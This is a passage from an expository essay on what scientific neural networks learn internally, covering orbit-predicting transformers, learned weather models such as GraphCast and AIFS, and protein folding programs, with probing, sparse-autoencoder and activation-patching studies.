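The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance. Their values always fall between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force they can give is less than twice the weakest. The simulated planets orbited at distances from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units, a range over which the true force on a given planet changes by a factor of almost 20,000. When the team ran PySR on the oracle's predictions instead, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples, so the errors did not come from the search program.

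The table is good evidence that the force predictions followed no single simple law. It does not show that the transformer computes cosines of cosines, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short one fits, the formula it returns is more or less arbitrary. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used shortcuts for particular tasks.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, which could have made the force test unfair. The team therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data. Since the masses in a system stay the same, the transformer only had to work out how the force changes with distance. The team also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motions. That transformer produced the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although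 the force does at least weaken with distance.

Three general-purpose chatbots from 2025, since superseded, did not do much better. The team gave them a planet's positions and ten true force values without saying what the values represented. Most of the chatbots' predictions for the remaining values were poor, although Newton's law appears often in the kind of text used to train such models.

The same researchers found a plausible reason for such failures in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then retrained one to reconstruct the board. The boards it reconstructed often contained mistakes, but usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. A network trained to predict the next move needs only the information about the board that affects that move. Similarly, a network can predict the rest of an orbit without learning the law of gravity.

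### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the transformer for the cause of the failure. Their main tool was the linear probe. To test whether a network's activations contain some quantity, such as a planet's distance from the Sun, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on each time. A computer then finds the weights that make

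w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + constant

match the true quantity as closely as possible. R² measures the match. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the quantity's natural spread, so an R² of 0.86 means an error of 37% of the spread, and 0.999 means 3%.

Liu and colleagues first probed the transformer's representation of position. Each of its 7,000 bins has its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers start out random, so bin 3,000 is initially no more similar to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, the best probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86. If every bin counts equally, that is a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A network that represents distances this inaccurately has little chance of learning a law that depends on distance.

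This diagnosis is not conclusive. The network's forecasts were accurate, so it must have had some usable way of relating positions, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe misses. Better evidence comes from new transformers that they trained with three general constraints, none of which refers to gravity.

The first constraint is smoothness. Liu and colleagues imposed it by feeding in coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so that neighbouring positions were similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that the predictions were worse. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a model uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off to infinity.

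Their second constraint, stability, deals with that. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network had to learn to correct errors. With this change, the network predicted better using ordinary numbers than using tokens at every amount of training data they tried.

The third constraint is a short memory. They let the network see only the last two positions instead of up to 100. In Newtonian mechanics two positions are enough, provided that the time step Δt is short:

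next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the Sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. One time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987), and it is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one, which is (1.0199, 0.1987). The Sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987). The acceleration is the only hard part of this calculation, so training a network to predict the next position from the last two pushes it towards computing something equivalent to the force.

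The probes found what this reasoning predicts. All the figures are approximate.

| | Two past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Prediction error | higher | lower |

When the network had a short memory, its activations encoded Newton's force almost perfectly, but with a long memory they encoded Kepler's ellipse instead. At intermediate lengths, the force became harder to read from the activations and the ellipse easier as the memory grew.

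The better predictor was therefore the less explanatory one. Liu and colleagues attribute its accuracy to noise. If each of two positions is off by 0.01, the straight-line part of the calculation alone is typically off by about 0.022, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. A team that chose between these networks by forecast accuracy would pick the one that uses ellipses. Probing it would answer much of the model question, but on the world question the team would, like Kepler, know the shape of the orbit but not the reason for it.

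Lemos and colleagues found the opposite, that their explanatory formula predicted better than the network. But they compared an exact law with a rough approximation to it, both using the same information, whereas Liu and colleagues compared networks that had different amounts of information. Astronomers get both accuracy and explanation by estimating a planet's position and speed from many past sightings and then applying Newton's law, so predicting orbits doesn't require choosing between them. Training for accuracy didn't lead the long-memory network to that combination, which gives some support to Posner and colleagues' proposal to build a preference for mechanisms into training.

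The simulated orbits also suited Kepler's description. Each planet orbited a single fixed star with no other planets present, so its path was an exact ellipse. A massive second planet would distort the ellipse, but Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would work better in conditions unlike those in its training data.

### What a probe can miss

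A linear probe can detect only the quantities that researchers choose to test for. Liu and colleagues could test for forces and ellipses because physicists have known about both for centuries. Even the choice of a short memory relied on knowing that Newton's equations need just two positions. If the planets had followed an undiscovered law, nobody would have known which quantity to fit. Vafa and colleagues' method also requires the researcher to specify the state in advance. It can show that a model does not use Newton's state, but not what the model uses instead.

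A high probe score can also be misleading. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied networks that predict video of a swinging pendulum. In six untrained networks with random parameters, formulas built from the activations still correlated with the pendulum's energy, in one case at 0.908. Even a random network passes on some information about the pendulum's position and speed, and a flexible enough formula can compute the energy from that. Linear probes are less flexible than Bao's formulas, but the risk is similar. A high score shows that a quantity is available in the activations, but the network may never use it.

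Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) encountered this problem in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, which studies transformers that predict the motion of a weight on a spring. Several standard methods can calculate the next position, each with its own intermediate quantities. The researchers tested for three of these methods and found the quantities for all three in the activations, so probing alone could not show which method the transformers used.

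They therefore proposed stricter criteria. The quantity should be readable from the network, and more so in networks that predict better. It should account for most of the variation in some set of activations. Most importantly, changing it inside the network should change the output in the way the method implies. They tried this intervention on a simpler task, in which a network sees examples of y = wx and must infer w and apply it to a new x. They altered the activations to set w to 0.5. The outputs changed as expected in 4 of 25 networks and partly in another 5. The intervention failed in the other 16, though many of the smaller networks did not seem to contain w.

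Bao's own method partly avoids the need to know the target. It searches the activations for any quantity that stays constant during one swing of the pendulum but differs between swings, which means assuming that something stays constant but not that it is energy. In three trained networks it found a quantity that matched the energy, with correlations between 0.967 and 0.975. In networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which steadily loses energy, it found nothing comparable. Bao then held the quantity constant while the networks made long forecasts. The error fell by about 3% in all three, whereas holding randomly chosen quantities constant usually made it much worse. In one of the three networks, however, 3 of the 20 random choices reduced the error more than the quantity that matched the energy.

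Cranmer and colleagues applied their method to a problem where nobody knew the formula in advance. In a simulation of the universe, dark matter gathers into clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter is around each one from the halos nearby. Their network produced a formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They then repeated the training without the densest fifth of the halos and tested on those:

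| | Error on halos like those in training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network did better on cases like those in training, and the formula did much better on cases unlike them. But the formula has seven fitted constants, and its discoverers could explain only why heavier and closer halos count for more, as one would expect of gravity. They left the rest for a later study, even though the simulation that produced the data runs on known laws of gravity. Like Balmer's formula in 1885, it was short and accurate but still needed an explanation.

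## Weather forecasting: opaque models in daily use

Physicists know the laws that govern the atmosphere about as well as they know the law of gravity. Differences in pressure push the air around, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and condensing water vapour heats it. But weather services need supercomputers to solve the equations that describe these processes. Learned models, which forecasters now use every day, skip most of that calculation, but nobody knows what they do instead.

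### Calculating the weather and learning it from examples

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It calculates how wind, temperature and humidity change over a few minutes, using the forces on the air in each box and the flow between neighbouring boxes. It repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a box, so even a physics-based model doesn't rely purely on physics.

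AIFS, the learned model of the European weather centre ECMWF, forecasts in six-hour steps, as WeatherNext Cyclones does. A ten-day forecast therefore takes only 40 steps, as Pinnington (2026) shows in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*.

AIFS replaces only one stage of ECMWF's work. Before a learned or physics-based model can run, ECMWF has to combine scattered observations with a recent physics-based forecast to produce an analysis, which is an estimate of the present weather everywhere, including places without instruments. ERA5, the usual training record, consists of analyses that ECMWF made the same way for past weather. A learned model's training data and starting point therefore both come partly from a physics-based model. ECMWF is testing a network that forecasts directly from observations, which would remove the physics-based model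 from the daily routine.

### From experiment to official forecast

The first learned models that could compete with physics-based ones appeared in February 2022, according to a timeline by Chantry (2026). Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed that November, Google DeepMind's GraphCast in December, and Microsoft's Aurora in June 2024. ECMWF made AIFS part of its official service on 25 February 2025 and runs it alongside its physics-based model, IFS. An ensemble version, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is, followed on 1 July. ECMWF finds that the errors of AIFS are typically 5–15% smaller than those of IFS for forecasts from a few days to two weeks ahead. The second version, introduced in 2026, also predicts ocean wave height, with errors about 10% smaller than those of IFS, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

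The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model in 2025. That year the model helped the center warn early that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model's errors in predicting a storm's position five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts. On storm strength it only matched the official forecasts, and a blend of several models did better. Lowry's figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* lists a co-author of the same name, so the figures are not entirely independent evidence, but other people can check them against the storms' recorded tracks.

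AIFS is much worse at forecasting storm strength. In 2025 it underestimated cyclone winds by almost 29 knots on average. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second model to correct them, which reduced the average shortfall to about 2 knots and the typical error to about 11, statistically indistinguishable from DeepMind's. *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for cyclone forecasts that China's Zhejiang Meteorological Observatory put into use in 2025.

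The ECMWF correction offers a clue to how WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts storm strength from data that blur the storm's core. The correction uses only the AIFS forecast, which has about the same coarse grid. The surrounding weather must therefore contain a good deal of information about the winds in the core, though nobody has said which part of it matters. A smaller DeepMind model also performs well with a grid spacing of 111 km, which is four times as coarse.

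### Rewriting activations as features

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out what a weather model computes. It examines GraphCast, which has 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast covers the globe with 40,962 points, called nodes, and passes information between them in 16 layers. Each node has 512 activations at each layer.

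A single activation rarely means much, because it can be high in many unrelated kinds of weather. The network seems to store what it needs as overlapping patterns across the 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate those patterns. It rewrites each node's activations as

v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b

Here v is the node's list of 512 activations. Each w is a feature, also a list of 512 numbers, and is the same for every node and date. Each α measures how strongly its feature is present at that node at that moment, and b is a constant list. At most 32 of the 4,096 α's can be nonzero.

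Suppose a node had only three activations, (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary contained the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The autoencoder could rewrite the node as 5 times the first feature plus 2 times the second. If the first feature appeared mainly in storms and the second mainly over deserts, a person could learn something about the node that was hard to see in the raw activations.

To find the α's, the autoencoder subtracts b from v, multiplies the result by a table of weights to get 4,096 scores, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each feature by its α and adds up the results. Training adjusts the table, the features and b to bring the sum as close as possible to the original activations. MacMillan and Ouellette used 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals, which gave them 2.39 billion lists of activations from GraphCast's eighth layer alone.

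The autoencoder gets no information about what the activations represent. The limit of 32 makes it efficient to have a feature for anything that recurs often. Researchers then look at where and when each feature is active and try to identify what it represents, as others have done with protein models.

### What the features matched

Many of GraphCast's features follow daily or yearly cycles. One is active over rainforests in daylight, and another over dry regions in the early morning. A third follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator.

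Two other features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other data because ice affects the weather. They stress that they have found only a correlation. This is fairly weak evidence for the claim, because sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that only followed the polar winter would also match it quite well.

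They repeated the analysis on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, so those rhythms are not evidence of learning, just as the traces of energy in Bao's untrained pendulum networks are not. But most of the untrained network's features simply marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather.

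Some features of the trained GraphCast network are active in the pattern of its internal grid and have nothing to do with weather. The grid's nodes come from repeatedly subdividing a 20-sided solid, and the nodes from the early rounds have more long-distance connections than the rest. Identifying features that match this grid helps explain how the network works, but doesn't explain the weather itself.

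To look for a cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette took maps on which volunteers and experts had marked tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021. They tested how well each feature alone could tell whether a node lay inside a cyclone. Only about one node in 10,000 does, so a detector that always answered "no" would be 99.99% accurate. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that the detector finds):

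F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The autoencoder's best feature for detecting cyclones, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48. A feature would get that score if 100 nodes lay in cyclones and it flagged 100 nodes, 48 of them correctly. The best single activation scored 0.01, which is close to guessing. This comparison somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because a linear probe that combined all 512 activations would probably do far better than any one of them. Still, the autoencoder was not trained to find cyclones, and its feature followed individual storms in every major ocean basin.

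### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

A feature that is active in cyclones might play no part in forecasting them. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore intervened on a forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm was about to intensify. At every six-hour step for ten days, they changed the activations in the eighth layer to

v + γ α w

where w is the cyclone feature, α its strength at that node and γ the size of the change. With γ = 0.1, for example, the feature becomes 10% stronger and everything else in that layer stays as it was.

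They tried values from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower pressure in the forecast. Ida kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest increase made the storm grow without limit. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Air circling a hurricane needs an inward force to keep it on its curved path, and a drop in pressure towards the centre supplies it. The balance is approximately

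g × slope = v²/r + f v

where v is now the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the strength of gravity, and f depends on latitude and accounts for the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure dips towards the centre. At 50 km from the centre of a storm at Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second needs a slope of about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 55 needs about 6.6, so wind that is 10% stronger requires a slope that is 20% steeper. If the feature had controlled only wind speed, strengthening it would have broken the balance. For moderate changes, wind and pressure instead changed together in nearly the right proportion. The forecasts also largely satisfied two more general laws, on the conservation of mass and on the balance between air pressure and the weight of air.

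This is good evidence that the feature influences how strong a storm GraphCast predicts. The source of the physical balance is less clear. MacMillan and Ouellette note that the later layers may simply correct whatever an intervention disturbs. They also don't explain how the first eight layers produce the feature or how the last eight use it. Someone who knew everything in their paper could predict roughly what turning up the feature would do, but couldn't forecast a storm the way GraphCast does.

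### One storm, many features

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues asked whether GraphCast really has just one cyclone feature. They compared features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They also trained five autoencoders on each of the 16 layers; the five differed only in their random starting numbers.

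At the eighth layer, their first autoencoder had a leading feature that matched cyclone positions with a typical F1 of 0.51, much like MacMillan and Ouellette's, while the second-best feature reached 0.20. In the other autoencoders a different feature led, with scores as low as 0.35, and in one case it barely beat the second. The "cyclone feature" is therefore partly a product of the particular autoencoder, and an explanation that relies on feature 3243 may not hold if the autoencoder is retrained.

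The way each property of a storm was spread across the features did recur. Liu, Li and colleagues calculated an effective number of features for each property. If two features match a property equally well and the rest not at all, the number is 2. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The measure for intensity is lenient, since a feature gets credit whenever it does better than one that is never active. But the result suggests that someone looking for a single feature that represents intensity might not find one.

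Liu, Li and colleagues also compared each layer's leading feature with the storm's position at the time and six hours later. The feature fitted the current position better in the first seven layers and the later position better from the eighth layer on. GraphCast thus seems to compute the storm's movement around the middle of the network, which begins to explain how it produces the forecast. They did not intervene on these features, so whether GraphCast uses them remains open.

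Evidence on Aurora is more limited. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear probes on its early activations, and the probes distinguished land from sea with 99.9% accuracy. That is unsurprising, because a map of land and sea is one of Aurora's inputs. Their probes detected 95% of cases in the hottest quarter of temperatures, but only 80% of those in the hottest hundredth. The data covered two and a half days, and rare cases are harder for any probe to detect.

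Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, found that the main differences among the activations of a small version of Aurora follow the seasons, while stormy and calm days overlap. They also applied attribution to the Great Storm of 1987 in north-western Europe. Their method starts from the network's internal representation of Europe and works backwards, dividing the credit at each layer among the numbers that contributed. Most of the credit went to the storm's centre and fronts. Blanking out the 1% of the input with the highest scores changed the forecast 3.3 times as much as blanking out a random 1%. This shows that the scores are better than chance, but it is a weak test, because deleting a storm should affect the forecast more than deleting scattered patches of ocean.

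### Classical experiments on a learned atmosphere

Researchers can also learn about a model without examining its internals, by giving it situations in which they know what should happen. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started with the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day. Pangu-Weather would normally change this average state, so they calculated that change once and subtracted it at every step. The simulated atmosphere then stayed the same until they disturbed it.

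In all four experiments, a local disturbance spread at a realistic pace. The researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents that.

- They heated the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds converged on the heated region as theory predicts, and over 20 days a train of waves spread into both hemispheres, more strongly in the one where it was winter.
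- They added a dip in the high-altitude flow over the western Pacific. A storm developed at the surface to the east of it, as happens in nature, and smaller storms formed behind. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker.
- They lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres in one area but left the air at rest. After an hour air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. The wind then strengthened and turned clockwise, and after six hours it was blowing around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
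- They placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while deeper ones grew quickly into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had grown rapidly died away instead.

The third experiment is the hardest to explain as memorization. Outside the deep tropics, a large dip in pressure almost never occurs without wind, so the training data must have contained few examples to copy. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. However, they compared the results with theory and earlier studies and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so the agreement is mostly in the pattern rather than the numbers.

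### Weather outside the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Forecasters worry most about the shift that occurs when a storm or heatwave is more extreme than any in the records.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such a shift on purpose. They trained one version of FourCastNet, NVIDIA's learned model, on data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above, and tested it on Category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately because it could not extrapolate from weaker ones. Another version, trained on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, showed some skill at forecasting them in that basin because it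 could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The result is similar for real record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind than three learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The further a hot spell exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. Newer models may do better. WeatherNext Cyclones forecast Melissa successfully, but its training data included other Category 5 storms, so its success doesn't answer Sun's question.

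These failures are hard to reconcile with Hakim and Masanam's results. A network that had fully learned the physics of hurricanes should be able to apply it to stronger ones, just as Newton's law applies to planets nobody has seen. The most likely explanation is that learned models capture relationships that hold across the weather they were trained on, some of which also hold in artificial situations, but not the laws behind them.

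### Accurate forecasts with the wrong physics

Ordinary scores measure the error in each quantity separately, so they reveal little about whether the quantities are consistent with one another. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six learned models and an American physics-based one on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones. For each event, it calculated physical relationships, such as how warm a cyclone's core is compared with its surroundings, and scored the forecasts from 0 to 100 on how well these agreed with ERA5. For one cyclone, Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures but by 9.5 points in the physical score. Among the learned models, Aurora was best at predicting the winds circling a cyclone's core and GraphCast was best at predicting the core's warmth, so naming a single best model would hide each model's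 weaknesses.

The problem can be worse at fine resolution. The Norwegian weather service developed Bris, a learned model with a grid spacing of 2.5 km over northern Europe. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) examined Bris's forecasts of Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The forecasts had fairly low average errors, but fine-grained noise in the maps upset several of the balances between wind, pressure and temperature. According to the paper, national weather services consider physical consistency a prerequisite for adopting such models.

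Developers can build some physical consistency into a model. AIFS now has limits that rule out impossible values such as negative rainfall, which substantially improved its rain forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The second version of AIFS also has properly formed circulation cells, in which air rises near the equator and sinks farther away. The first version lacked them, but Clare and colleagues found that this improvement did not translate directly into better scores. Developers who selected models by score alone would therefore have little reason to fix such a fault.

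A model that passes every test of consistency could still be wrong about how the weather develops. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that many different behaviours can satisfy a limited set of physical laws. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, energy would still be conserved, but the planets would not move in ellipses. Lassen and colleagues therefore looked in ERA5 for relationships between waves high in the atmosphere and later changes in the circulation around the Arctic, and checked whether three learned models reproduced them. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the Chinese model FengWu each departed from those relationships in a different way, which their ordinary forecast errors did not reveal.

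### Where forecasters need an explanation

Forecasters can manage without an explanation of how a model works for everyday weather, because they find out within days whether a forecast was right and can compare thousands of forecasts a year with what happened. If reliability is enough to justify trust, forecasters can trust these models in ordinary conditions. But a good record is informative only while conditions stay the same, and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, has gone wrong twice because ECMWF changed the data it starts from.

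In one case, AIFS predicted rain under clear skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes fixed spots where the model forecast rain day after day, including one in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The excess was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. Pinnington traces it to a new version of IFS, which had altered the estimates of soil moisture. Rain wets soil, so the two go together in the training data, and AIFS had learned to predict rain from wet soil even though the causation runs mostly the other way.

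ECMWF retrained AIFS with 100 times less weight on soil moisture, and the false rain disappeared in July 2025. The new version was just as accurate overall. The engineers had repaired one fault without explaining the rest of the network. But they discovered the fault only after AIFS was in service. Someone who knew that the network relied on soil moisture could have foreseen trouble before the data changed.

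The second problem arose in 2026, when a new version of IFS improved how it represented sea ice and the ocean. When the first version of AIFS started from the new analyses, its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*) retrained it with five months of data from the new system, which removed most of the added error, though temperatures over the Arctic remained a weak spot. They chose between two ways of retraining by trying both, since they didn't understand the network well enough to predict which would work.

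DeepMind's forecasts of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around at first, according to Lowry, although they ended up with the smallest errors of any. The Hurricane Center prefers to change its forecasts gradually because officials use them to decide on evacuations. When a model suddenly moves a storm towards an island, forecasters have to judge whether the danger is real. They can look for the process that caused the change if the model is physics-based, but with DeepMind's they can compare other models or wait for the next run, which leaves less time for an evacuation.

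## Protein structure: what folding models have learned

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular shape. Determining the shape of a single protein in the laboratory can take months or years, whereas forecasters find out within days whether a weather model was right, so biologists have even more to gain from a program that makes predictions. By 2021 experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the amino-acid sequences of billions.

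AlphaFold2 takes a protein's sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms. Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). They had entered it in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), which is less than the width of an atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

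Biologists want to know both a protein's final shape and how a real chain folds into it. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape but does not simulate the folding. How it computes the shape from the sequence is a separate question, and its steps need not resemble those of a folding chain.

### The clue from evolution

In principle, physics is enough to predict a protein's shape. The chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the one that best balances the attractions and repulsions among its parts and with the surrounding water. Older programs such as Rosetta score candidate shapes with a hand-designed energy formula and search for the best score. The formula is hard to get right, and the search is enormous. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

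Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) explain in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold2 uses evolutionary evidence to narrow the search. It first collects and aligns the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so positions that change together tend to be in contact.

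Suppose position 12 has a positive charge in half of the related proteins and a negative charge in the other half, and the same is true of position 80. If the two positions varied independently, they would have the same charge in half of the proteins. If they almost always have opposite charges, they probably sit next to each other in the folded protein, even though they are 68 places apart along the chain. A program can use this clue without any physics.

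ESMFold does not use the collection of relatives. It relies instead on ESM-2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. Models of this kind seem to pick up much the same clue. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strongest links through which they pass information between positions join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

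### Turning a helix into a hairpin

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) traced how three programs predict a protein's shape from its sequence: ESMFold, OpenFold (a public reimplementation of AlphaFold2) and Boltz-1, which follows the design of the newer AlphaFold 3. Most of the computation happens in the trunk, a long series of blocks (48 in ESMFold).

The trunk keeps two sets of activations. The sequence representation has a list of numbers for each amino acid. The pair representation has a list for each pair, so a protein of 200 amino acids has 40,000 of these lists. After the last block, another part of the program turns both representations into positions in space.

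Lu and colleagues concentrated on two simple shapes. In an alpha helix, the chain winds into a coil. In a beta hairpin, it runs fairly straight, makes a tight turn and comes back alongside itself. The researchers used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a program into another:

1. They ran the program on a donor protein containing a hairpin and saved the activations for that region at every block.
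2. They ran it on a target protein that has helices and replaced the activations for 15 to 20 amino acids with the donor's.
3. They let the program finish and checked whether the region came out as a hairpin.

They also did the reverse, putting helices into proteins with hairpins. Using 200 target proteins and ten donors for each region, they ran about 10,000 trials. When they replaced both representations throughout the trunk, the donor's shape appeared in about 40% of trials.

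To find out which blocks mattered, the researchers patched one representation at one block at a time for each of the roughly 4,000 successful pairs. In ESMFold and OpenFold, patching the sequence representation worked only in early blocks, and patching the pair representation worked in later ones. The order was the same for sheets of four strands and for contacts between distant parts of the chain.

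To trace how the information moves, they then patched the sequence representation in ESMFold's first block. The pair representation came to resemble the donor's within about ten blocks. When they cut the connection from the sequence representation to the pair representation during those blocks, the resemblance did not develop and hairpins almost never formed. Cutting it only after block 12 made no difference. The early blocks therefore transfer information about the amino acids to the pair representation, which then largely determines the shape.

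In Boltz-1 this transfer happens early because the design includes the connection only in the first four blocks. ESMFold and OpenFold have the connection in every block, but training concentrated the transfer in the early ones. Patching Boltz-1's pair representation also worked almost anywhere after the first four blocks, so its two stages are less distinct.

### Chemistry first, distances later

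One thing the early blocks write is electric charge. Lu and colleagues averaged the sequence activations of positively charged amino acids and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones. The result, scaled to a standard length, is a list of numbers, v, that they could use to steer the program. If s is the list of activations for one amino acid, then

s + αv

is more like the list for a positively charged amino acid, and s − αv is more like the list for a negatively charged one. The number α sets the strength of the change.

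They took pairs of neighbouring helices and made the activations of one more positive and those of the other more negative, without changing the sequence. In all three programs this turned some pairs into hairpins, mainly when they intervened in early blocks. A chemist would expect this, because opposite charges on facing strands help hold real hairpins together.

The controls also came out as expected. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. Stronger steering changed the distance more, and random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

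Steering hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, gave a different result, which suggests that steering does more than disturb the program generally. Many helices have one face that avoids water and another that mixes with it. When the researchers steered the two faces in opposite directions, the face that had avoided water became more exposed, by 43 percentage points in ESMFold, 39 in OpenFold and 24 in Boltz-1.

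In the late blocks, the pair representation encodes the distances between amino acids. Linear probes could read these distances with an R² of about 0.9 in all three programs, but they did poorly at the start of the trunk. Shifting the pair activations in the probe's "closer" direction also produced hairpins, mostly in middle and late blocks. This half of the finding is less surprising, because ESMFold is scored during training partly on structural information read directly from the trunk.

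The three programs even store the information in similar ways. Lu and colleagues used a linear formula to convert OpenFold's pair activations into ESMFold's format, then patched them into ESMFold. Patching at the best block produced hairpins in about 15% of trials, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activations and 10% for Boltz-1's. An explanation of one folding program may therefore apply to others, which would considerably reduce the number of unexplained models.

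The steering results do not show whether the programs have learned physics. Since opposite charges stabilize hairpins, facing strands in the training proteins must often carry them, and a program that had learned only this association would respond to steering in the same way. Many patches also failed, and some of the altered structures had colliding atoms or broken chains. The two stages also do not describe how a real protein folds, because they are steps in a calculation, whereas the charges and distances in a real chain affect one another all the time.

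### Dictionaries for the trunk and the language model

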